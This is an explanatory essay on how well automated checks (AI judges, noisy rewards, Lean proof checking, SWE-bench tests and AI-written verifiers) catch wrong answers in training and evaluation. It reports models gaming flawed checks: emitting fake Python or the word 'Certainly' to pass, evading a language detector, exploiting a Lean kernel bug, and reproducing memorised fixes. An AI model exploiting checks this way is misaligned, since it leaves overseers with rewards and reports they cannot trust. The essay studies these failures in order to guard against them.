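If the landlord writes a thousand more test cases but every rent in them is above $1,000, they will still miss any error that affects only lower rents. Comparing the program's output with last year's bills is more likely to reveal such an error, because those bills include the tenant who pays $800.

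Using different AI models as checkers provides less independence than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies judge how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. The ground truth was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation:

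effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0 percent of the time, against 71.8 percent for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time. Kohli calculated that nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99 percent of the time when they all agreed. By this formula, an unlimited number of similar judges would count as only about 2.6 independent votes.

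Some of these shared errors may not be errors. People disagreed about many of the sentence pairs, so a model could be marked wrong for giving the answer that a large minority of people chose. But Kohli also found about two effective votes on a different task, where the judges chose the better of two responses.

### Why training is worse than random error

Unlike retrying, training shifts the model toward whatever passes the check. If some kind of wrong answer reliably passes, the model will produce more of it, so b rises during training even though the check stays the same.

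A model can't learn to exploit a check's errors if they are random. Suppose the check ignores the answer and flips a coin one time in ten. No kind of wrong answer then passes more often than any other. Right answers still pass more often than wrong ones, so training still favors them.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, put this into an equation. A common training method compares each attempt with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. Right attempts earn a on average and wrong ones earn b, so the difference between them drives learning:

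dp/dt = η × (a − b)/σ × p²(1 − p)²

Here the constant η sets the learning speed, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If a is greater than b, the share of right answers rises, and errors in the check only slow the rise. If a equals b, the model learns nothing. If b is greater than a, the model gets worse until it is always wrong. Rad and colleagues found the same boundary when they trained a small model to write Python with a deliberately faulty check.

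The equation applies at each moment, so it is reassuring only while *a* stays above *b*. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the model can influence the errors. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimals, a task where they always knew the right answer and could build any flaw they chose into the check. Both models initially got about 20 percent of the problems right.

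| Check used in training | Qwen3-1.7B, right after training | OLMo3-7B, right after training |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts any answer within 10 percent of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

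Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen's score by only 3.4 points, but accepting any answer that contained one particular word could ruin its performance. When the word was "python", the model learned to write imitation Python code followed by an arbitrary number, which passed every time. When the word was "Certainly", the model opened with it and then mostly did the sum properly, but once nearly everything passed, the check provided little signal for improvement. When the check accepted near misses, b rose to almost 1 by about step 50 of 500.

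How often a check accepted wrong answers before training predicted the damage poorly. In one variation, Egashira and colleagues made the check accept near misses only on one side of the right answer. It accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but led to worse results, apparently because it pushed the model toward consistently guessing too high or too low. The effect also depended on the model. A different version of Qwen never wrote the word "python" during training, so that flaw did it no harm. When the "python" flaw worked only half the time, the models no longer exploited it, presumably because right answers still passed every time.

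False rejections were less dangerous, because the model could learn to avoid them. When the check rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to get past the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Egashira and colleagues also conclude that random errors have little effect on final performance. That seems to understate the effect on OLMo, which lost 13.5 points when the check randomly rejected half of its right answers.

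### How much error training tolerates

In several experiments, training worked well despite a faulty check. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems and sometimes reversed the test results for an entire group of attempts. Reversing up to 20 percent of groups lowered performance by less than one point on average, and reversing 30 percent lowered it by about two. Performance dropped substantially at 40 percent. These estimates are rough, and the true loss at 20 percent could be almost three points.

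Reversing all the results in a group is a mild error, though. It reverses the training signal from that group, but if this happens to 20 percent of groups, the other 80 percent outweigh them, and the average signal still points the right way at 60 percent strength. Reversing 10 percent of individual results did more harm, lowering the best scores by roughly three to five points. One likely reason is that when all eight attempts at a problem are right, reversing all eight still leaves no difference between them, but reversing one makes a correct attempt look like the only failure.

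Plesner and colleagues also redrew their random errors each time the model was given a problem, so these runs contained no consistent flaw for the model to find. When they replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether the code would pass, the result depended heavily on the judge. The model's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 with the real tests.

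Other results also suggest that training can tolerate some errors in the check. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), standard training reached an average score of 48.4 with a clean check, 47.8 when the check wrongly rejected 10 percent of right answers, and 46.8 when it wrongly accepted 10 percent of wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a Qwen model reached 72 percent on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards were reversed on 40 percent of questions, and 76 percent when none were reversed. But a Llama model collapsed when 30 percent were reversed, even though a − b is still 0.4 at that level and the equation predicts only slower learning.

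Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that wrong answer keys do harm training. Earlier researchers had trained a model on answer keys that were supposedly all wrong and seen nearly as much improvement as with correct keys, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16 percent of those answers were right. A model trained only on the answers that were actually wrong scored 8 to 10 points lower than one trained on correct keys, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in the right format.

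They also tested human mistakes. Of 600 questions from a widely used set for training models to write database queries, 372 had errors. Models trained on the original set were 5 to 12 percent less accurate than models trained on a corrected version.

"Destructive" is a strong word for some of these results, since making 10 percent of the mathematics answer keys wrong lowered scores by only 1.5 points. But Zhu and Kang tested a more realistic kind of error than random reversals. A wrong answer key is wrong every time the model sees the question, and theirs came from a model's mistakes, so the model in training could easily produce the wrong answers that were rewarded.

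However, a lasting error doesn't always get worse. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) studied gaps that occur naturally in the tests for short programming problems. It found that these gaps inflated the reward during training by about eight points but barely changed accuracy on new problems, and that false acceptances did not grow over 800 steps. Perhaps a gap in one problem's tests is of little use on the next, whereas a word like "python" worked on every problem. In documented cases of reward hacking, models have found loopholes that work on other problems too.

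The apparent tolerance may also be due more to the models than to the checks. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and few used models above 32 billion parameters. One Qwen model improved by 21.4 points on a mathematics benchmark with completely random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. Researchers disagree about why, but one suggestion is that the Qwen model had already seen the benchmark's problems. Whatever the reason, a model that improves when trained with a noisy check hasn't necessarily learned from the check.

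Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring a and b on the model's own outputs at both the start and the end of training. This requires knowing whether some of those outputs are correct, which can be expensive to find out, especially when people have to do the checking. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes training without these measurements by trusting the check only when it rejects an answer. If right answers nearly always pass, a failure is strong evidence of a mistake, even when a pass is weak evidence of a right answer. With a = 0.95, b = 0.05 and p = 0.3, about 98 percent of rejected answers are wrong.

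Egashira and colleagues alternated the faulty check with a perfect one. For the milder flaws, using the perfect check on one step in ten was enough to bring performance close to normal. Preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every other step. Even then, in most cases the models kept the trick but learned to combine it with correct reasoning, and so passed both checks.

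## Compilers and proof checkers

Formal checks are the least likely to accept a wrong answer. A formal check is a program that compares the text of an output with exact rules, such as the grammar of a programming language or the laws of logic. It can catch only errors that break those rules, so even a flawless check may pass a program that bills tenants the wrong amount.

The main kinds of checks can be roughly ranked by how many errors they can rule out. The stronger checks can rule out more, but someone first has to state exactly what the program should do.

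| Check | What goes in | What a pass certifies | What it leaves open for the late-fee program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | A text and a grammar | The text is well formed | Everything the program does |
| Type checking | A program and the types of its values | No operation receives the wrong kind of value, such as a date in place of a rent | Whether $50 is a minimum or a maximum |
| Static analysis | A program and a list of known defects | The tool found none of those defects | Defects that the tool missed or that aren't on the list |
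| Model checking | A program and a property, such as "the fee is never below $50" | No run within the tool's limits breaks the property | Longer runs and other properties |
| Machine-checked proof | An exact statement and a proof | The statement follows from the definitions and axioms | Whether the statement matches the lease |

Developers often use parsing so that other software can read a model's answers. They might require a "fee" field that contains a number. Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues point out in *Specifications* (2024) that such formats typically describe an output's syntax and not its meaning. If the correct fee on a rent of $800 is $50, an answer of 40 still fits the format.

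Type checking catches more, including calls to functions that don't exist, one of the best-known mistakes in AI-written code. Willison (2025), in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, argues that these inventions do little harm because you get an error as soon as you run the code. That is slightly too strong, because in Python an invented function causes an error only when the program reaches the line that calls it. If that line handles rents below $1,000, the landlord's tests on higher rents will never reach it. A compiler for a language such as Java or Rust finds the missing function before the program runs.

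Willison argues that the real danger comes from mistakes that no compiler catches. A program that wrongly treats $50 as a maximum may contain only real functions and correct types. It may also have sensible variable names and helpful comments, which make it easier to trust.

Static analysis tools search a program for known kinds of defects without running it. In *Beyond QASecClaw*, Al Mamun, Islam and Ameen (2026) ran two of them on 2,740 cases from a synthetic Java application built for testing security tools. The tools flagged 1,375 of the 1,415 vulnerable cases and nearly half of the safe ones. If a developer treated the absence of a warning as a pass, only about 53% of the safe cases would pass (a ≈ 0.53), along with about 3% of the vulnerable ones (b ≈ 0.03). The tools may miss far more vulnerabilities in ordinary software.

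A model checker explores every state that a program can reach. (The "model" is a mathematical description of the program, not an AI model.) Many programs have too many states for this, so a bounded model checker examines only runs in which each loop repeats up to a set number of times. If a run breaks the property being checked, the tool returns a counterexample, a set of inputs that should make the program fail.

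Al Mamun and colleagues tested JBMC, a bounded model checker for Java, on 111 programs with known verdicts. It established the property for 64 of them. For another 25, it found a counterexample that also made the program fail when the researchers ran it. All 89 verdicts were right. Another 12 counterexamples did not occur in a real run, and all involved text strings or JBMC's own stand-ins for Java's libraries. A developer can expose a false counterexample by running the program, but a false success is harder to detect because it comes with no proof that a separate program could check.

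### Letting a model interpret the checker

Al Mamun and colleagues tested having a language model read the checker's output and give the final verdict. They used 32 of the Java programs and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model from 2024. Without feedback, the model averaged 12.7 correct verdicts, one incorrect verdict and 18.3 unresolved cases over three runs. With JBMC's raw output, its correct verdicts rose to 22.0 and its incorrect ones to seven. It answered far more often, but the share of its answers that were correct fell from about 93 percent to 76 percent.

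A fixed procedure without a language model did better. It accepted JBMC's verdict if the tool had established the property or if a counterexample made the real program fail, and otherwise left the case unresolved. It got 26 programs right, left six unresolved and made no mistakes. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the model had no information about which counterexamples did not occur in a real run, and some of those may have misled it.

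That explanation does not apply to another test, in which the researchers showed the model four defective programs, each with a valid counterexample, in three runs. The model declared the program safe in 11 of the 12 cases. Asking it to play five specialists and vote did not help.

They also asked the model whether a piece of evidence applied to a given program, and it rejected 70 to 100 percent of the valid counterexamples. In the responses they inspected, it rejected evidence of a defect because the program was defective, which was what the evidence showed.

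A stronger model would probably avoid many of these mistakes. The models in Han and colleagues' tax experiment improved a great deal when they could run their programs and revise them. But they used the feedback to repair their programs, and the repaired programs still had to pass an outside test. Where a tool can determine the answer, a developer seems to gain nothing by letting a model overrule it.

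### How Lean works

A developer can use a machine-checked proof to establish that a program is correct for every input, and a mathematician can use one to establish a theorem without asking a colleague to read the argument. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that in practice a computer has to do it.

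Lean verifies proofs by type checking. It treats a statement as a type, and a proof of the statement as an object of that type. For example, a proof that A implies B is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Given that function and a proof of A, Lean can apply the function to the proof and confirm that the result is a proof of B. A fairly small program within Lean, called the kernel, checks every step.

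People and AI models rarely write these objects out in full. They write short commands called tactics, which simplify an expression, for example, or split a problem into cases. Parts of Lean outside the kernel turn the commands into a complete proof object and pass it to the kernel. *Lean* (Subramanian, 2026), a set of notes on an MIT lecture, describes the design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. If a buggy tactic or a guessing model produces an invalid proof, the kernel should reject it. In the terms of the previous section, b is close to zero, so it doesn't matter how low p is.

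The kernel itself can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that a simple rule for halving and tripling numbers always leads to 1. The disproof was invalid but exploited a kernel bug, according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, a forum post by skybrian that quotes Lean's developers. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows, and reported it. The developers pushed a fix within an hour.

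The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that code had to manipulate Lean in a particular way to trigger the bug, so an ordinary proof was unlikely to do so by accident. A model in training is a greater worry because a proof of a contradiction would earn the reward on every problem, like the word "python" in Egashira and colleagues' experiment. The independent checker nanoda did not have this bug, but it had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both.

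### Proving the wrong thing

Even a perfect kernel only checks that a proof establishes the statement it is given. Suppose the landlord wants a proof that the late-fee program is right for every rent, and a model writes this program and this statement in Lean:

```
def lateFee (rent : Nat) : Nat := 50

theorem fee_is_right (rent : Nat) :
    lateFee rent = max 50 (5 / 100 * rent)
```

The statement sets the fee at $50 whatever the rent is, though it looks like the lease, which sets the fee at five percent of the rent or $50, whichever is larger. "Nat" means that all the numbers are whole numbers, and Lean drops the remainder when it divides whole numbers, so 5 / 100 is 0. The program always returns 50, so it satisfies the statement. Lean will accept a proof of this, and the program will bill a tenant who owes $120 only $50.

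Every step of that proof is valid. The model made the mistake when it translated the lease into Lean, and Lean can't check the translation because the lease isn't part of its input. The landlord could still catch the mistake by testing the formula on a known case, such as the $120 fee on a rent of $2,400.

Mathematicians can make the same kind of slip. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, gives a version without the word "positive". Lean's whole numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false. Anyone could prove its negation and appear to have refuted Fermat's theorem.

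Sometimes the statement is correct but covers less than people assume. In the talk *Lean*, Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), describes how a general-purpose AI rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved it correct. The theorem says that if you compress any data smaller than one gigabyte and decompress the result, you get the original back. This is a stronger guarantee than any number of tests could provide, but a "compressor" that didn't make files smaller could also satisfy it. The theorem also doesn't cover how fast the program runs or how it handles corrupted files.

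The limits of such a proof can matter a lot in security. In February 2026, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* reported five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries that contained formally verified code. CE Labs, which makes the libraries, replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified part. The two companies are in a bitter dispute, but both claims could be true, because the vulnerabilities could be in the unverified code. Users of the libraries are exposed to flaws in either part.

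### What mathematicians inspect

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to mislead the user, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. A model that has learned to get proofs accepted by any available means calls for the same precautions as a person trying to cheat.

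First, someone other than the prover has to compile the code and make sure the compilation includes the file with the main theorem. They then have to check the axioms, the assumptions that Lean accepts without proof. A prover can add a new axiom, even a false one, or write "sorry", a command that tells Lean to skip a proof. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on. The list should contain at most three standard axioms, and a skipped proof appears there as an extra one.

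For the strictest test, the manual recommends a tool called comparator. A person writes the theorem's statement in a separate, trusted file. Comparator then builds the proof in a sealed-off environment, rechecks it with the kernel and confirms that it proves the trusted statement. This stops a model from swapping in an easier theorem. Comparator doesn't help if the trusted statement is wrong, and even it was vulnerable to the July bug.

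Someone still has to read the statement, because its name may not reflect what it means. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that a person can prove a complicated statement named "TheRiemannHypothesis" that has nothing to do with the Riemann hypothesis. Lean also lets users redefine the whole numbers, so a reader has to trace each term in the statement back to its definition. For some famous problems, the maintainers of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, have already written and checked the statement.

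Reading the statement may take much less work than reading the proof. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* notes that readers of an earlier OpenAI release had twelve formal statements to check instead of 249 pages. The contrast is even greater for Fermat's Last Theorem, which fits on one line, while Anthropic's formal proof of it is 13 million lines long. The Xena blogger's own computer ran out of memory trying to compile the proof, but a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory succeeded.

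Other statements are very long. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. A reader needs about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-generated library to understand what the proof establishes. The Xena blogger had met nobody who claimed to have checked the trickiest definitions carefully. According to the blogger, the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

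This argument has some merit. If a definition left out one of the groups, the theorem would be false and would have no proof. But the argument applies much less to errors that make the theorem too easy to prove, such as a definition so broad that it includes groups that don't belong on the list.

Errors of this sort could spread, because later proofs reuse definitions from earlier ones. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large effort to put mathematics into Lean but oppose calls to do it as quickly as possible. They expect a badly run effort would be more likely to do lasting damage than merely to waste resources.

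### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released on October 6, 2026 show how far formal checking has advanced and how much checking readers still have to do. About 45 percent came with some Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on.

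According to Xena, none of the three withdrawn papers had been formalized. This is weak evidence that Lean kept such errors out of the formalized papers. All three withdrawals came from a single error, and about 55 percent of the papers had no Lean code, so the error was more likely than not to fall among those papers by chance. A better reason for confidence is that Lean's kernel would reject a proof in which a wrong sign broke a step.

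Retraction Watch reports that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs and correcting statements, among other changes. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, suspects that people will find more errors.

Having Lean code also doesn't mean that a paper's main result has been checked. Of the 290 theorems that came with code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the conjecture, but anyone who saw it beside the paper could easily assume that it did.

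In November, Xena found that many of the papers with code had not yet gone through the full set of tests, though there was no particular reason to expect failures. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman goes further in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), calling belief in Lean-verified claims "basically an appeal to authority". That is fair for a reader who neither runs the code nor reads the statement. But unlike with an ordinary appeal to authority, a doubter with a big enough computer can run the check without OpenAI's permission.

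### The Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. Its model proved that a smooth fluid, initially at rest, can develop a singularity in finite time, meaning its speed becomes infinite. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and verify the proof in Lean, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*.

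Hales lists the result as "forced blowup" because an outside force acts on the fluid. With no force, a fluid at rest stays at rest. If the force could become infinite, the theorem would be easy, since you could pick almost any flow that blows up and calculate the force needed to produce it. The theorem is hard because the force has to remain smooth, so someone who inspects the Lean statement should check that condition first.

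*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that the formal proof in OpenAI's Lean code also does not correspond to the written proof in its paper. If the Lean statement is right, the formal proof still establishes the theorem, however different the written argument may be. But a reader who studies the paper to learn why the fluid blows up can't assume that Lean has checked the written explanation.

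Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem. No program can therefore translate every possible text correctly, but people can still check a particular translation. The more practical danger is that an AI may change a passage's meaning to get a version that compiles. Comparator prevents this for the theorem's statement, which a person supplies in advance, but not for the written proof.

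## Software tests, answer keys and simulated environments

A machine-checked proof can cover every input, but somebody first has to state exactly what the program should do. Tests require much less, often just the correct output for a particular input. For example, a landlord who couldn't write the lease in Lean can still work out that a tenant who pays $2,400 in rent three weeks late owes a $120 late fee.

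A software test for a program that calculates late fees on rent runs it on a chosen rent and date and compares the fee with the expected one. An answer key allows the same comparison for outputs that can't be run, such as a model's numerical answer to a physics problem. If the model is an agent that logs in to a landlord's billing system and sends bills, a program can inspect the system afterward instead of relying on the agent's report that it sent them. The program might search the database to confirm that the tenant has exactly one new bill, for $120, and that nobody else's balance has changed.

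SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, grades models with tests from real projects. Each problem comes from an issue that developers of an open-source Python project have already fixed. The model gets the description of the issue and the code from before the fix, and it writes a change. The grader then runs two sets of tests that were not shown to the model. One set failed on the old code and should now pass, and the other consists of regression tests, which passed before and should still pass.

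### What a failure proves and what a pass proves

If the late-fee program returns $40 on a rent of $800, it is wrong, no matter how many other rents it gets right. A single failing case proves a fault if the program should handle that input and the expected result is correct. Even a thousand passing cases prove only that the program is right on those cases, so any wider conclusion assumes that the untested cases are like the tested ones.

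That assumption is especially weak when the check covers only one symptom. *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, a December 2025 post by the software security company Trail of Bits, describes a crash in Vendetect, a tool that searches for copied source code. The developer using the tool asked Claude for help. Claude blamed a function that calls itself, rewrote it and submitted the change with a detailed explanation. The reviewer, who had created Vendetect, ran the new version and found that it no longer crashed but also no longer produced any output. Claude had broken the tool's logic while fixing a bug that didn't exist. The crash came from two files whose names differed only in capitalization, which a Mac normally treats as the same name.

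Vendetect's unit tests, which check individual parts of the program, correctly failed as soon as the reviewer ran them. The misleading check was whether the program still crashed, since a program that does nothing would pass it.

Full test suites also miss some bugs. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model called Arbiter to find bugs in programs written for coding contests. When Arbiter flags a bug, it has to produce a counterexample, and a separate judge confirms that the input is legal and that the program fails on it. Deng and colleagues describe two programs that had passed every official test in the 2026 USACO contests but failed on inputs Arbiter produced.

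One program, written to analyze games between cows, had a loop whose number of steps grew with the square of the number of cows playing the same strategy. Arbiter gave all 200,000 cows the same strategy, so the loop needed 40 billion steps and the program ran out of time. The other program used zero to mean "no minimum has been set", although zero was also a legal minimum. It failed on an input of just 14 bytes.

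These cases aren't isolated. Deng and colleagues also used a collection of 1,046 programs that had passed another contest site's standard tests before a user found an input that broke them. Arbiter found a working counterexample for only about 63 percent of the programs known to be faulty, so a program may still be wrong even if Arbiter finds no counterexample.

### Tests that are too easy and too strict

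METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examines how often passing programs fall short in practice by comparing SWE-bench's tests with the judgment of software maintainers. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written changes, nearly all of which had passed the tests. The maintainers were not told whether a person or an AI had written each change.

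The maintainers also reviewed human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 percent of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68 percent, so a rate of 34 percent became a score of 50 percent. Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests, and roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. The maintainers rejected some for poor style, some for breaking other code, and some for not fixing the original issue.

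Nobody wrote the tests to measure style, so code that passes them but is rejected for poor style isn't exactly a false acceptance. Such rejections still matter to anyone who takes a score of 60 percent to mean that the model can handle 60 percent of a project's issues. The models in the comparison date from 2024 and 2025 and had one attempt each, whereas a human developer would normally revise after feedback. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems.

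The tests seemed to reject valid changes only rarely. METR also had the maintainers review changes that had failed the tests on 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid change on only one of them.

OpenAI found many more false rejections by examining problems that models failed. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explained why OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that engineers had screened for unfair tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent, or 82 problems. OpenAI chose problems that were likely to be flawed, so that rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but the 82 problems mean that at least 16 percent of the 500 are flawed. Epoch AI had earlier been confident that the rate for the whole benchmark was between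 5 and 10 percent.

The most common flaw was a test that required a detail missing from the problem description. In one case the tests import a function named "get_annotation", so a correct fix that uses any other name fails before the tests check what it does. Other tests checked for features the description left out. For one problem, the tests cover three bugs that the original developers had fixed together, but the description covers only one.

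A model can still pass such tests if it has memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required an "edit_only" parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI also got models from three companies to reproduce original fixes or the exact wording of some problems. Passing unfair problems like these is better evidence that a model has seen the answer than that it can program.

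OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some have tests that are too strict, some have tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass, and some have vague or misleading instructions. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the full set, found that 15 to 24 percent of the tasks were unsolvable. The two estimates are compatible because OpenAI also counted tasks that were too easy to pass.

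Leading models improved from 23.3 to 80.3 percent on SWE-Bench Pro in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, at least 10 of those 80 points must come from broken tasks. Some of these passes are probably incomplete fixes, and some may be copied solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

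### Why checks reject good solutions

Bercovich (2026), in *Good Benchmarks*, attributes many overly strict tests to task writers who solve the task first and then build tests around their solution, so other correct solutions fail. Some tests check that a particular software library is installed when the task doesn't require it. Bercovich drew these lessons from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents that work by typing commands.

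Bercovich suggests that a task is well specified if two experts, working only from its description, would write tests that accept the same solutions. The task involving the money order in the mail slot fails this standard because two lawyers could list different fees as the correct answer.

Developers increasingly have AI models write the checks, partly to produce training problems in large numbers. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, tested how well this works. They gave 19 models the instructions for 222 tasks and asked for a program that would accept every valid solution and reject every invalid one. They then ran these programs on 4,993 hidden test cases in four groups, shown here with equivalents for the late-fee program:

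| Group | Cases | Correct verdict | Late-fee equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | 222 | Pass | The landlord's own program |
| Valid variants | 1,344 | Pass | A program that gets the same fees by a different method |
| Ordinary errors | 2,629 | Fail | A program that omits the $50 minimum |
| Attacks | 798 | Fail | A program that reports success without computing a fee |

The AI-written checks were much better at rejecting bad solutions than at accepting good ones. Depending on the model, they accepted 21 to 70 percent of valid solutions and rejected 79 to 96 percent of invalid ones. The checks written by GPT-6 Astra, which had the best overall score in the main comparison, accepted 67.4 percent of valid solutions and rejected 94.6 percent of invalid ones.

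Most of the false rejections in these averages came from checks that rejected everything. In a separate batch of runs, roughly a third of Astra's checks did this. If the same share applies to the main results, Astra's other checks accepted nearly all of the valid solutions and at most about 8 percent of the invalid ones.

One useless check that Astra wrote, for a bank's customer-service task, listed the tools an agent could use but left out one that only looks up a customer's past disputes. The check rejected all nine valid solutions because they used that tool. For a retail task, Astra identified office products by keyword but left out headphones, and the check again rejected every valid solution.

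The agents had tried to test their checks, but some tested them only on solutions that fit their own mistaken assumptions, as when a landlord's model misreads a $50 minimum as a maximum and then writes test cases to match. Others submitted a check that no valid solution had yet passed.

Running the check on one solution known to be correct would expose a check that rejects everything, but not the "get_annotation" problem, because the original developers' fix uses that name and passes. Catching that kind of fault requires a second correct solution that does things differently. Bercovich also recommends temporarily adding hints to the instructions, including the intended method. If an agent still fails with that much guidance, the check may be at fault.

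A check that rejects everything only wastes the training problem, because every attempt scores zero. A check that accepts only one of several good methods does more damage, because it teaches the model to avoid the others.

Long-used checks can also be faulty. Yin and colleagues selected 267 tasks from existing benchmarks, then discarded 45 because the original checks or answer keys contained errors. In 35 of the discarded tasks, all from Terminal-Bench, the software that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

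### When the answer key is wrong

An answer key can mislead if whoever solved the problem made a mistake or if the question allows more than one answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished problems from theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert up to about a day. Physicists often express such results as formulas, but the same formula can be written in many ways. Using a language model to compare them would introduce another source of error, so the researchers instead gave the agents specific values to put into the formulas and compared the resulting numbers with the key.

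The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, got 49 of the 50 problems right. After the final runs, the researchers found that two problems did not fully specify which conventions to use, so more than one number was defensible. Their answer key accepts the conventions the agents chose. With only one accepted number per problem, a correct calculation could have been graded as wrong.

Errors in an answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose that three of the 50 answers in a key are wrong. A model that solves 25 problems might lose one or two points to these errors, which is minor compared with its 25 real mistakes. A model that solves 49 would have about three right answers marked wrong and only one real mistake, so most of its apparent failures would come from errors in the key. This is why audits of the problems that strong models fail tend to find so many flaws.

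When a strong model's answer differs from the answer key, someone should redo the calculation. But rechecking only these disagreements can raise the model's score and never lower it, because problems where the model and the key have the same wrong answer still count as correct.

### Practice websites

Answer keys and tests are harder to use for agents that act on the world. An agent learning to use a real shopping site might place real orders or get blocked, and nobody can reset the site for another attempt. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) avoided these problems by having an AI coding agent build working copies of 149 websites, each with its own database. On average, a copy cost $3.60 and took about 84 minutes to build.

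The researchers then had language models write 7,400 tasks along with programs to check them. In one task, an agent must sort the apartments in Columbus, Ohio by price and report the name and price of the first one. The checking program gets the correct answer directly from the copied site's database. After training on successful attempts, two small models improved by about 6 and 9 percentage points on a separate benchmark of websites they hadn't practiced on, so what they learned was useful beyond the copied sites.

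But when four graduate students checked a small sample of tasks, they found the automatic verdict correct only 76 percent of the time. The most common problem was that resetting a site changed its random data, so the stored answer no longer matched the listings. Chae and colleagues write that rerunning the checking programs reliably fixes this, and they defend the checks as deterministic and auditable. Anyone can trace an error to its cause, which is an advantage over asking a language model to judge, though a deterministic check can still give the same wrong verdict every time.

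The copies were also imperfect. The students found that the search function worked 81 percent of the time. A more basic limitation is that a program can inspect only what its author thought to record. An agent that sends the right bill to the late tenant but also sends eviction threats to all the other tenants would pass a check that covers only the billing table.

### Reward hacking

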